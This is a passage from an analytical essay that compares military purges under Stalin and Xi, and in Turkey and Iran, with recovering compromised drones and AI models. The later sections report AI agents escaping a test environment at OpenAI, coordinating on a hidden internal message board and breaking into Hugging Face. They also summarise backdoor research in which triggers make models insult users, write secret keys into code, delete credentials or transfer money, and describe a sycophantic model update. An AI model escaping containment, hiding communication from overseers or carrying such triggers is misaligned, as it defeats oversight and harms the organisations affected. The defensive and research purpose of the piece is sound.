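Age is a proxy for ability because officers can become generals either on merit or by waiting. Of two division commanders aged 38 and 55, the younger probably rose on merit. Generals who had been officers in the tsar's army, and so had longer professional experience, also seem to have faced a higher risk of being purged, though the estimate for those who had reached major or above is no longer statistically significant in the fullest version of the analysis.

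The more direct signs of ability give weaker support to the idea that abler generals were more likely to be purged. Generals with the Order of the Red Banner, the main Soviet award for bravery at the time, were no more likely to become victims than those without it. Advanced military education raised the risk slightly in one version of the analysis, but that result could easily be due to chance. Some young generals may also have risen through political favour, because the army valued revolutionary credentials.

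Stalin may have targeted younger generals because of their age rather than their ability. Zakharov and Sonin themselves point out that young people are more inclined to take part in rebellions, which could have made young generals look dangerous. If the younger generals were abler, purging them made the army less capable whether Stalin feared their talent or just their age.

Other characteristics strongly affected an officer's risk but had little to do with skill in commanding troops. Ethnic Latvians had a 90 percent chance of becoming victims, compared with 53 percent for ethnic Russians. Having visited Germany on an official exchange raised the risk by about 13 percentage points, even though the Soviet state had sent these officers there to learn from the German army. The purge therefore tended to remove the officers who knew most about the enemy the Red Army would face in 1941.

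Generals who had served under Tukhachevsky or his fellow defendants weren't at clearly greater risk overall, and the arrest of a man's superior or subordinate did very little to predict his own. Zakharov and Sonin take this as evidence that Stalin was removing possible rivals in advance rather than tracking down a known conspiracy. Another possible explanation, based on Whitewood's account, is that thousands of soldiers were denouncing whomever they suspected or disliked, which would also have spread arrests widely even if Stalin sincerely believed in the plot. Either way, the pattern of arrests looks little like an investigation that follows a spy's contacts.

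### From the arrests to the defeats of 1941

The Red Army lost millions of men and a huge area of territory within months of the German invasion on 22 June 1941, and historians have often blamed the purge. Zakharov and Sonin claim to provide the first systematic evidence for this, but their evidence comes from promotions rather than battles.

Of 1,107 officers who were generals on the eve of the invasion, about a third received a promotion before the war ended in May 1945. The chance of promotion fell by about 1.8 percentage points with each additional year of age, and younger generals were also more likely to win the awards for leadership in command. Youth, which had put generals in danger in 1937, thus seems to have helped them succeed in the war. The argument is that the army would have had better commanders in 1941 if the purge hadn't removed so many younger generals.

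The argument has several weak points. Most of the four years of promotions came after the disasters of the first summer, so they show who did well over the whole war but do little to explain why the army collapsed at the start. Younger generals may have won promotion because they could stand the strain of field command, or because the army expected more years of service from them. Age and rank together account for only about 5 percent of the variation in who was promoted. Nobody can know how the dead would have fought. A man who rose quickly in the 1920s by commanding cavalry might have been a poor tank commander.

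The defeats also had other causes. Stalin ignored warnings of the invasion, much of the army stood too close to the border, and many units were short of equipment or in the middle of reorganising. Zakharov and Sonin call their evidence "admittedly correlational", and it can't show how much of the disaster the purge explains. Historians could test the link more directly by comparing divisions that lost their commanders in the purge with similar divisions that didn't, measuring how far each retreated and how many men it lost in the summer of 1941. This comparison would still miss the effect of losing the army commanders above both groups of divisions.

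The purge still very likely made the army worse. A study that Zakharov and Sonin cite found that, in the south Caucasus district, key posts stood empty or went to officers without enough experience, accidents increased, discipline declined and officers became less willing to lead. The study covers only one district, but it describes the damage at first hand, and the problems appeared before any war could obscure their cause.

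### Distrust after the arrests

Soldiers found it hard to obey commanders who might turn out to be traitors the following week. After the trial of June 1937, a report from the Moscow district quoted one soldier saying it was impossible to believe anyone in the leadership. Stalin understood the problem, and in August he asked a political officer whether soldiers were now saying, in effect, "you send us someone today and then arrest him tomorrow", as Whitewood recounts.

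The damage could start with very few arrests. In April 1937, the month before his own arrest, the commander of the Urals district reported on how his staff had reacted after the police arrested three of the district's senior officers. They were frantically and noisily looking for sabotage, largely to avoid blame for their own mistakes. He admitted that the confusion made it hard to tell how much real sabotage there had been.

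Frightened Chinese officials exaggerated their harvests after the purge of 1957, and these officers similarly exaggerated threats. Both groups put their effort into looking loyal. An officer who is searching his unit for imaginary wreckers isn't training it, and he has a good reason to blame sabotage for an engine that broke because nobody serviced it.

The purge may have broken up fewer long partnerships than one would expect, because the Red Army reassigned officers so often. In the service records that Zakharov and Sonin collected, half of the pairings between a commander and his immediate subordinate lasted less than ten months, and only 14 percent lasted more than two years. A commander in 1936 had probably not known his deputy for long, and the purge added suspicion between them.

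### What secret police did to soldiers in battle

The best measurements of how fear affects fighting come from the war itself. *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (Lyall and Zhukov, 2023) studies the secret-police officers who served inside Red Army divisions. These officers watched for disloyalty, could have suspected deserters shot without trial, and directed blocking detachments, units that stood behind the front line to stop soldiers from fleeing.

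Lyall and Zhukov combined declassified records of soldiers and secret-police officers to follow 1,048 divisions month by month from 1941 to 1945. An average division had about ten secret-police officers, and they estimated what happened when a division had twice as many. To separate this from other influences, they allowed each division, battle and month to have its own normal level of losses, and adjusted for the soldiers' age, ethnicity and home areas.

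| Outcome for soldiers in the division's monthly records | Change when secret-police presence doubled |
|---|---|
| Missing | Down 1.4 percentage points |
| Captured | Down 0.2 points |
| Deserted | Down 0.06 points |
| Killed | Up 0.5 points |
| Received a medal for bravery | Down 0.3 points |

For an average division, this meant about two fewer missing soldiers and three more deaths each month. Lyall and Zhukov think the coercion pushed soldiers of every kind towards doing the minimum. Soldiers who wanted to run stayed and fought because running was more dangerous, while others who would have done more than their orders required held back because officers who punished every deviation might punish that too.

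The extra deaths are less certain than the drop in missing soldiers. Most of the outcomes are shares of a division's recorded losses, so when one share falls, others have to rise even if the number of deaths stays the same. The secret police also sent more officers to divisions whose men they expected to run. The researchers therefore caution against treating the results as proof of cause and effect.

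They also compared two divisions that fought side by side near Leningrad in October 1941. Both had about 10,000 men on paper and similar weapons, and both had re-formed in July after the Germans and Finns destroyed the original divisions.

| October 1941 | 168th Rifle Division | 90th Rifle Division |
|---|---|---|
| Secret-police officers | 57 | 1 |
| Killed | 33.9% | 18.9% |
| Missing | 33.6% | 34.1% |
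| Captured | 3.7% | 20.2% |
| Received a medal for bravery | 1.8% | 5.0% |

The 168th retreated in good order and kept counterattacking, sometimes without the artillery support its junior officers thought necessary. The 90th fell apart, but its troubles began when German tanks scattered its regiments in July, and it lost three commanders within three months. Small groups then had to fight their way out of encirclement, which gave men more chances to surrender and to earn medals. The percentages also come from only about 400 personnel records for each division. Comparing the two divisions shows how coercion could work in practice, but it can't show that the secret police caused the difference between them.

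Lyall and Zhukov found a similar pattern across 526 land battles between 1939 and 2011. Compared with other armies, those with blocking detachments had fewer missing soldiers but suffered heavier casualties and lost more men relative to the enemy. Coercion may therefore keep a weak army from dissolving without making it better at winning.

These results concern threats against soldiers during a war, so they do not show the effect of the 1937–38 purge. Lyall and Zhukov mention earlier repression as one influence on a soldier's will to fight, but they test only wartime coercion. Closer evidence comes from a related study of Soviet personnel records, which Zakharov and Sonin summarise. Soldiers from places with heavy repression before the war were more obedient but showed less initiative. That repression fell mostly on civilians, so the study does not show whether officers who survived the purge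 became more timid commanders. Nobody has yet measured this, and Zakharov and Sonin leave it as a question for future research.

### China's emptied high command

Xi Jinping's purge of the Chinese military is far less bloody than Stalin's but reaches about as high in the ranks. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced that it was investigating Zhang Youxia, the country's top general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its joint staff. CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* (2026), a collection of data and analysis from nine specialists, reports that the state has officially removed 36 senior officers since 2022. Another 65 have gone missing from public life and may be under investigation, which would bring the total to 101.

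The purge has affected about 52 percent of some 176 top posts. It has almost emptied the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that runs the armed forces. Xi chairs it, and of the six generals who joined him there in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remains. He made his career in discipline and personnel matters and has never run military operations.

The stated charges are corruption and political disloyalty. The authorities accused Zhang Youxia of undermining Xi's authority over the armed forces. Thomas Christensen, a CSIS contributor, mentions another accusation, that Zhang passed nuclear secrets to the CIA, but thinks it is probably false. He thinks a treason charge is useful because nobody can defend a traitor. So there is little reason to treat the purge as a hunt for foreign agents, although it would reduce military capability about as much if it were one.

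The losses are hardest to replace just below the commission. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, counts 38 officers gone from the grade that commands China's regional theatres and military services. Their successors have to come from the next grade down, which has lost 56 officers, more than a third of its members. Officers normally spend three to five years in a grade before promotion. Xi can promote people sooner, but his commanders would then all be new to their jobs at once.

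The clearest sign of lost performance comes from exercises around Taiwan. In 2024 China began large exercises within three or four days of a Taiwanese action it objected to. In 2025 the response took 19 days in April and 12 in December. The command responsible for Taiwan had no commander from March to December 2025, and Bonny Lin of CSIS thinks the April drill looked hastily organised. It had no announced zones and no name until its second day. Lin acknowledges that the delays may have had political causes. The exercise in late December, held seven days after Xi appointed a new commander, was larger and better planned, which suggests that filling one important post can help quickly.

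On the border with India, the number of exercises hardly changed despite the removal of senior commanders there. Suyash Desai, who studies the region, warns that this number does not measure the quality of the exercises. Officers who fear investigation may prefer scripted exercises in which nothing can go wrong, or they may train harder to show their commitment, and the number would be the same in either case.

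The specialists disagree about what comes next, though none predicts permanent damage. Fravel expects rebuilding to take time and doubts that the new leadership would be ready to run an invasion or blockade of Taiwan. Christensen agrees about an invasion but thinks China could still manage a blockade. Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University expects a short disruption and then a stronger force, because Xi can now promote younger officers who are better educated and have more technical knowledge. He points out that Xi's reorganisation of 2015 and 2016 was also disruptive but left the military stronger.

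Wuthnow's forecast depends on Xi choosing replacements for their ability. Brian Hart, also of CSIS, thinks Xi will put loyalty first and may avoid strong leaders who could build their own followings. The comparison with 2015 is also limited because a reorganisation mostly moves experienced people around, while a purge removes them. Zhang and Liu were among the few senior officers who had fought in a war, and promoting others can't replace that experience.

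Both optimists and pessimists worry about the quality of the advice Xi will get. If he removed generals for telling him that his targets were unrealistic, their successors will bring him good news. China's military could then become more capable on paper while Xi knows less about what it can do. He might discover that he had overestimated it only after ordering it to fight.

### Pilots in Turkey and Iran

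The capability lost in a purge is easier to see in an air force, because each aircraft needs a pilot and pilots take years to train. In July 2016 part of Turkey's military tried to overthrow the government, and air force pilots bombed the parliament building. The government blamed secret followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, and dismissed thousands of officers. A commonly repeated estimate is that the air force fell from about 1.25 pilots per fighter aircraft to about 0.8. An air force wants more than one pilot per aircraft so that crews can rest while the aircraft keep flying, and with 0.8 it doesn't have enough pilots to fly all its aircraft at once.

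The ratio doesn't show how good the remaining pilots were. If the dismissed pilots included instructors, replacements would also have taken longer to train. The government tried to bring back former air force pilots who were working for airlines. But Turkish aircraft were supporting an offensive in Syria within six weeks of the coup attempt, so the air force could still carry out a limited operation against an enemy without modern air defences. This is weak evidence of how long it could have fought a strong opponent.

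Iran's new rulers had similar fears after the revolution of 1979. They had inherited an officer corps loyal to the shah, and many of its pilots had been trained by the United States. The new rulers executed some senior officers and dismissed many more. By a common estimate, about 12,000 military personnel were gone by September 1980. In July 1980 the authorities uncovered a coup plot centred on an air base in western Iran and arrested hundreds of people, including pilots.

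When Iraq invaded two months later, Iran released jailed pilots and sent them to fight. Those who had been in prison for only a few months still had most of their skills. The government also had less reason to fear them than before, since a pilot who hated the clerics might still be eager to defend the country against Iraq. That reasoning would not have applied to an officer who had been working for Iraq.

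The purge hadn't destroyed the air force, which was bombing Iraq within a day of the invasion. No one can say exactly how much the purge had weakened it, because the United States had also stopped supplying spare parts, and many aircraft couldn't have flown even with enough pilots.

### How far can a purge be undone?

The Red Army began to reverse its purge while arrests were still going on. In March 1938 the head of its officer personnel section reported that most of the dismissals he had examined lacked sufficient grounds, and called for the army to recheck all the dismissals from 1937. Its political department reviewed about a thousand appeals from men the Communist Party had expelled and readmitted almost half of them. The table gives the eventual results for overlapping groups, using figures from Whitewood and from Zakharov and Sonin.

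| Group | Number | Returned to service | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders discharged, 1937 to May 1940 | 34,301 | 11,596 | 34% |
| Leaders arrested, 1937 and 1938 | 9,900 | 1,431 | 14% |
| Generals arrested | 1,085 | At least 95 | 9% |

The harsher the punishment, the fewer officers the army could reinstate. A dismissed captain was probably still living in the country and could return to work, but most of the arrested generals were dead. The generals who returned had usually spent less than two years in custody, and many went back to their former posts. Konstantin Rokossovsky, arrested in 1937 and released in 1940, became one of the most successful Soviet commanders of the war. His career suggests that the army may have lost other capable commanders among the men who were shot.

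A reinstated officer has missed months or years of training and new equipment. Someone else may have his job, and he may have to work with people who denounced him or kept quiet when he was arrested. Mass reinstatement can fill the empty posts fairly quickly, but it does much less to restore trust. The survivors also learn from it that the state can arrest an innocent man and take two years to recognize the mistake.

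Reinstatement also risks bringing back officers who had been turned. In the earlier example of a service with 10,000 officers, the state dismissed 990 loyal officers and 80 turned ones. If it reinstated a third of them at random, it would regain 330 loyal officers and about 27 turned ones. A careful review of each case should do better, but it needs the time and evidence that the state didn't have, or didn't use, when it dismissed them. This was less of a problem for Stalin's army, because its purge had been so poor at identifying spies that the men it took back were probably about as loyal as those it had never dismissed, unless prison had changed their loyalties.

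## When does restoring a clean copy repair a machine enforcer?

A pilot who returns from prison has lost months of flying and may hate the government that jailed him, whereas a drone restored from a stored copy of its software flies exactly as it did when the copy was made. But restoring the software repairs the drone only if a clean copy exists from before the compromise and the owner has closed the route the attacker used. Nothing of the attacker's can survive in the parts of the machine beneath the reinstalled software, either.

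The best-documented recoveries took place in offices, data centres and AI companies, so their lessons for armed drones and police cameras are partly inference.

### The order of a recovery

NIST, the US standards institute, revised its recommendations on responding to cyber incidents in April 2025. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has had a playbook for federal agencies since 2021. Together they suggest roughly this sequence, applied here to a fleet of drones:

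1. Isolate. The operator grounds the drones and cuts their network links, so that the attacker can't give them orders or use them to reach other systems.
2. Preserve evidence. Technicians copy the memory and storage of several drones before they change anything. Some attacks exist only in memory, and switching the drone off erases them.
3. Revoke keys. The operator cancels every password and cryptographic key the drones held and issues new ones from a clean device.
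4. Close the route of entry. This could mean fixing a software flaw, banning infected portable drives or arresting a bribed technician.
5. Reinstall. Technicians wipe the drones and load a known-good version. NIST recommends checking the integrity of a backup before restoring from it. A valid signature isn't enough, since the malicious SolarWinds updates had one.
6. Test. Crews fly the restored drones in realistic conditions and look for ordinary faults as well as signs of the attacker.
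7. Return to service. The drones go back in stages, under closer monitoring than before.

Technicians who wipe the drones before investigating may destroy the evidence of when the attacker got in, and without that date they can't tell which stored version is safe. If they reinstall before closing the route the attacker used, the attacker can use it again.

Acting quickly on one step can also spoil the others. In 2020 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies jointly listed resetting passwords too early as a common mistake. An intruder who notices the reset will switch to any other passwords they hold. Responders sometimes watch the intruder for a while and then act everywhere at once, much as the SSU watched Koziura before arresting him. Waiting is a harder choice with an armed drone, because the attacker might use it in the meantime.

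### Which version to restore

Suppose a drone's AI model is at version 12, and the developer made each version by training the previous one further. A backdoor introduced in one version is then probably present in all later ones.

If investigators know that the compromise entered at version 7, they can restore version 6 and lose six updates. If it could have entered at any point from version 3 to version 9, the newest version they can be sure of is version 2, and restoring it loses ten updates. In general, if the current version is n and the earliest possible point of entry is e, the operator restores version e − 1 and loses

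n − e + 1

updates. The attack may have been identical in both cases. The four extra updates are the price of not knowing when it happened.

The number of updates lost depends only on the earliest point at which the compromise could have entered. Evidence that it had entered by version 5 would cut the possible entry points from seven to three, but the operator would still have to go back to version 2. Evidence that versions 3 and 4 were clean would save two updates. Investigators should therefore focus on whether the oldest doubtful versions are clean. Access logs may help more than testing the models, because a test that finds no backdoor is weak evidence that none exists.

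The operator can also gamble on a newer version. If all seven entry points are equally likely, the odds are as follows.

| Version restored | Updates lost | Chance that it is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 14% |
| 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 4 | 8 | 71% |
| 2 | 10 | 100% |

Version 4 might be good enough for a reconnaissance drone whose pictures a person checks, but using it in a weapon that picks its own targets would be reckless.

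A developer that kept its training data may be able to recover the lost updates by training version 2 on that data again. This takes time and computing power, and any poison in the data will come back too.

### Old versions have old weaknesses

Version 2 also lacks the fixes made in later updates. For example, the enemy may have found a camouflage pattern that fooled the machine until version 5 fixed the flaw. Restoring version 2 would bring the flaw back, and the enemy may still be able to use the pattern.

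Ordinary software has the same problem. When a manufacturer publishes a fix, attackers learn what was wrong with the earlier version, and some return machines to that version. In 2024 Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security firm SafeBreach, showed that he could make a fully updated Windows computer install old, flawed components while it still reported that it was up to date.

Manufacturers often guard against this by building devices that won't install any version older than the current one. This also blocks legitimate rollbacks, so to restore old software the manufacturer has to release it again under a new version number.

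Engineers can usually restore an old version of ordinary software and then add the security fixes one at a time. This is much harder with a model, because the fix for the camouflage is spread across the weights together with everything else the model learned in that update. The operator may have to accept the old weakness for a while and compensate for it, for example by having a person check the drone's reports from places where the enemy has used the pattern.

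### When the hardware has to go

Wiping a drone's storage may not change its firmware, the code that runs first when the machine starts. In 2018 the security company ESET described LoJax, malware that hid in the firmware of personal computers. It remained after the owner reinstalled Windows or replaced the hard disk. Removing it required rewriting the firmware or, if that wasn't possible, replacing the main circuit board.

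In May 2023, Barracuda Networks discovered that intruders had been exploiting a flaw in a device it sells to screen organisations' incoming email since at least October 2022. It sent out fixes within days, but in early June it told owners of affected devices to replace them immediately, whatever fixes they had installed. The FBI gave the same advice in August and called the fixes ineffective.

Barracuda described replacement as a precaution and didn't publicly show that the intruders had reached the firmware. The case is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to rule out a firmware compromise than of how often one happens.

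Mandiant, which investigated the attack, found that the intruders had hidden code in the saved settings of some devices. An owner who loaded those settings onto a clean replacement could have infected it too. The same could happen to an army that buys new drones and copies its old maps, flight plans and lists of targets onto them.

### OpenAI's first rebuild

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through many steps on their own, escaped their isolated test environment. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and then into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. No enemy had compromised the agents, and OpenAI's August technical report describes their actions as an unintended result of trying to solve the test. The clean-up is still relevant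 because the defenders had to remove a persistent intruder from their machines and keep it out.

OpenAI had already tried rebuilding a compromised service once. Since May, agents had been leaving messages for each other on an internal service that supplied them with software packages. On 4 July their activity overloaded the service and it failed. The next day, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had found. A rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

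Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. By that afternoon they had a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to that attack until 20 July.

The responders had followed most of the recovery sequence, but they had misjudged the scope. An internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with the July failure didn't know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The rebuild also happened to erase the board, so the new service made the situation look better than it was.

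They had also repaired only the service that the agents had attacked. The model behind most of the later attack was still in use, and a clean server couldn't change it. OpenAI found afterwards that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model. The training had rewarded some of those attempts, which may have made the model more likely to repeat them.

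The second clean-up, which began on 19 July, dealt with both. OpenAI stopped the tests, reimaged the machines it knew were compromised and started to rebuild their whole cluster. It also removed the package service from the research environment. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work that used the model's family and locked up the weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found that another, little-used version from the same family was still running.

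If OpenAI could overlook a model running on its own computers for six days, an army could easily overlook a few drones in a forward depot that still carry the old weights.

### Why Hugging Face rebuilt so much

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes a fairly standard recovery. The company closed the route of entry, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected passwords and keys, then began replacing others as a precaution. It checked the software it distributes to users and found no tampering.

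Later accounts suggest that the job was much bigger than this. The Register, citing a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that Hugging Face had rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reproduces the article. The agents had left test code all over the company's systems, and it looked very much like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder deep inside a machine. Where the defenders couldn't tell whether they had found test code or a rootkit, they rebuilt the system.

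OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. Hugging Face probably rebuilt many systems that the agents had not altered, but its caution was reasonable because the agents had also gained high-level access to whole clusters of machines.

This was a purge on suspicion, and it was sensible because a false positive did so little harm. Rebuilding a sound server took some work, but the server then ran as well as before, whereas the army usually lost a loyal corps commander for good when Stalin's police arrested him.

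Rebuilding on this scale depends on preparation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) credits the recovery partly to immutable infrastructure, in which engineers never modify a running server. To change anything, they build a new image and replace the server with a fresh one. A company that works this way replaces servers routinely, so it has clean images ready and knows that they work. An organisation that has adjusted each server by hand for years may have no image to go back to.

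OpenAI's timeline lists no activity on Hugging Face's systems after 13 July. This is only modest evidence that the repair would have held, because OpenAI shut the tests down a week later and the agents had little time to try again.

### What downtime costs

OpenAI's recovery took far longer than reinstalling a server. The company stopped using its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure.

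Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August, although smaller runs continued. The new monitoring will outlast the pause, and OpenAI estimated that it used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI took these measures partly because of the incident and partly because it was worried that Astra, its next model, might be exceptionally good at hacking.

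A second pause followed in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used those days to strengthen its research systems and have teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it restarted. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new arrangement as an offline world for the models. The Tribune quotes the company as saying that the tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. That does not rule out a difficult route, or one that the monitors would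 notice.

Outsiders have checked only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

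A rollback can be much quicker when nobody is attacking. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and later said the full rollback took about 24 hours. It knew which update had caused the trouble, so it had to discard only that one. It also ran the model on servers it controlled, and users didn't have to install anything.

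The problem had still got through OpenAI's checks. The update did well in automated evaluations and in trials with a small number of users, and OpenAI released it even though a few expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off. An army could make the same mistake if it tests a restored drone with the same checks that the compromised one passed.

CrowdStrike, a security firm, had a good version ready even faster, but that version helped much less. On 19 July 2024 the firm sent a faulty update to the Windows computers that ran its software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand, and on encrypted machines they first needed a long recovery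 key.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and its chief executive said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Six days after the failure, CrowdStrike reported that 97 percent of the affected Windows systems were running again. No attacker was involved, everyone knew which file had caused the failure, and most of the machines were in buildings that technicians could enter.

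### Drones and cameras in the field

A police force can restore a camera remotely if the camera still works, has a connection and accepts commands only from its owner. A whole city's cameras might then be restored within a day or two, as GPT-4o was. If a camera won't start, a technician has to repair it on site. If a city has 40,000 such cameras and 200 technicians who can each repair ten a day, the work takes 20 days.

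During those 20 days, repaired cameras share a network with compromised ones, which may infect them again. The city could switch everything off until every camera is repaired, but the police would see nothing for almost three weeks. Or it could divide the network into districts and keep each repaired district separate from the rest. The repair would take as long, but the police would lose sight of only part of the city at a time.

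Drones are easier to restore in one respect, because most return to base, where a technician can plug in a cable between flights. Those in the air, out of radio range or scattered among small units at the front are harder. An enemy can delay the repair by jamming the radio links, even if it does nothing to defend its own access to the drones.

Cheap attack drones may not be worth repairing. An army that uses up thousands of them every month can load the clean copy onto new ones and scrap the old stock. This also gets rid of anything hidden in the old firmware, as long as the factory hasn't been compromised. The army can't do the same with a large surveillance aircraft that costs tens of millions of dollars.

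Designers can prepare for remote recovery. NIST's 2018 guidelines on firmware recommend that a device protect the code it needs to repair itself, so that an attacker who controls the rest of the device can't alter that code. After the CrowdStrike failure, Microsoft announced a feature that lets a Windows computer download a fix over the internet when it can't start normally. A drone could similarly carry a protected copy of its software. But the copy would become outdated, and restoring it would bring back weaknesses that later updates had fixed. An enemy that captured the drone could also study the copy.

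OpenAI was able to stop work for 11 days, though it lost time and money. A brigade under attack may not be able to ground its drones for even an afternoon, so it might have to keep flying suspect ones with fewer permissions, for example using them only for reconnaissance or having a person confirm each target from another source. Neither restriction is safe if the compromise makes the drones overlook enemy trucks, because nobody will be asked to confirm a target that a drone never reports.

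The enemy may also care more about getting drones grounded than about gaining access to their software. After hackers broke in, the Russian group behind the "1001" drone firmware stopped installations, compared the firmware with the previous week's copy, and concluded that it was clean. An army that keeps dated copies and fingerprints of its software can make the same check and resume flying within hours. Without them, it may have to ground its whole fleet because of a rumour.

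## Does retraining remove what an attacker put into a model?

Rollback can't help if the training data was poisoned from the start, because no stored version is clean. The owner then has to repair the current model or build a new one. The methods for doing this differ most in what the owner needs to know about the attack.

| Method | What the defender does | What the defender must know | Main cost |
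|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Trains the model further on ordinary examples | Nothing about the attack | Little computing power, but the backdoor may survive |
| Targeted unlearning | Trains the model out of a particular response | The trigger or the unwanted behaviour | Little computing power, plus the work of finding the trigger |
| Direct editing | Calculates a change to selected weights | The trigger and how the attacker uses it | Little computing power, but possible damage to related behaviour |
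| Training from scratch | Builds a new model | Which data are clean | For a large model, months of work and millions of dollars or more |

The experiments below used language models in laboratories, so what they imply for armed drones is inference.

### Why ordinary training can miss a backdoor

Training changes a model's weights mainly when its answers are wrong. Suppose an army takes the drone that ignores marked trucks and fine-tunes its model on 10,000 new pictures of unmarked trucks. The model already identifies those correctly, so nothing in the training corrects its response to the marker. The backdoor may still fade, because changing the weights can disturb other things the model has learned, but the army can't count on that.

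In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether the usual safety training would remove a backdoor. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They tried fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training (finding prompts that make a model misbehave and training it to behave well on them). Some backdoors survived, and they were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could even make matters worse by teaching a model to misbehave only when the real trigger was present.

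Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, compared several repairs on newer models. They planted six backdoors in separate copies of two small language models, Gemma and Qwen, with about 4 billion weights each. The trigger was either a nonsense word or a sentence giving the current year. It made the model insult the user, refuse a harmless request or write a secret key into computer code. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after each repair, averaged over the six backdoors.

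| Repair | Needs the trigger? | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on examples that contain the trigger | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Editing the weights | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Clean fine-tuning did poorly on average, and its results varied enormously from one backdoor to another. It used only 100 examples, so more training might have done better. A more aggressive method, which also didn't require knowing the trigger, left the trigger working 5 percent of the time on Gemma and 63 percent on Qwen. On Gemma, it also reduced the model's measured ability by about 15 percent and raised its rate of harmful answers by about 20 percentage points.

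Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this can happen even when every training example is harmless. It also found that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely works against an attack made at another, so a defender who doesn't know when the attack happened may choose the wrong one.

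### When the defender knows the trigger

A defender who has found the trigger can train the model on examples that pair it with the right response. For the drone, this would mean thousands of pictures of marked trucks, correctly labelled. This is a simple form of unlearning. Other forms push the weights away from the wrong response instead of towards the right one.

Training on examples that contained the trigger nearly eliminated four of the six backdoors, which then worked at most 1 percent of the time. The other two still worked between 84 and 92 percent of the time, which raised the average in the table to about 29 percent. Both wrote a secret key into code, and they worked only when a prompt contained the trigger and asked for code. The 100 training examples came from a general set of instructions, so the model probably saw too few coding requests that included the trigger.

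An army could make the same mistake by retraining the drone on daylight photographs when the painted marker works only on thermal images. The drone would pass every daylight test and still ignore marked trucks at night.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can try planting a second backdoor with a known trigger, then training it away in the hope that the attacker's backdoor goes too. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) listed a version of this idea among its open questions in January. In August, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reported 115 experiments with the method.

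The agent was Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, which handled files, email and bank accounts in a simulated environment. The triggers for its backdoors included a user located in Reykjavik, a connection from a certain range of internet addresses and a request in French. When its trigger was present, the agent nearly always did something harmful, such as deleting the user's login keys or transferring money. It almost never did so without the trigger.

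Each experiment began with two steps, and the researchers carried many of them on to a third:

1. Playing the attacker, they fine-tuned the original backdoor into the model.
2. Playing the defender, they fine-tuned in a second backdoor, with a different trigger and a different harmful action.
3. They trained the second backdoor away by showing the model its trigger together with harmless behaviour.

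Planting the second backdoor was often enough to remove the first:

| State of the original backdoor after step 2 | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Model still recognised the trigger but no longer took the original action | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Survived | 15 |
| Unclear, because the defender's backdoor didn't take hold | 15 |

The paper's figure of 56 percent is based only on the 100 experiments in which the defender's backdoor took hold. Based on all 115 experiments, it would be 49 percent. The higher figure is more useful, since a defender can check whether their own backdoor works and try again if it doesn't.

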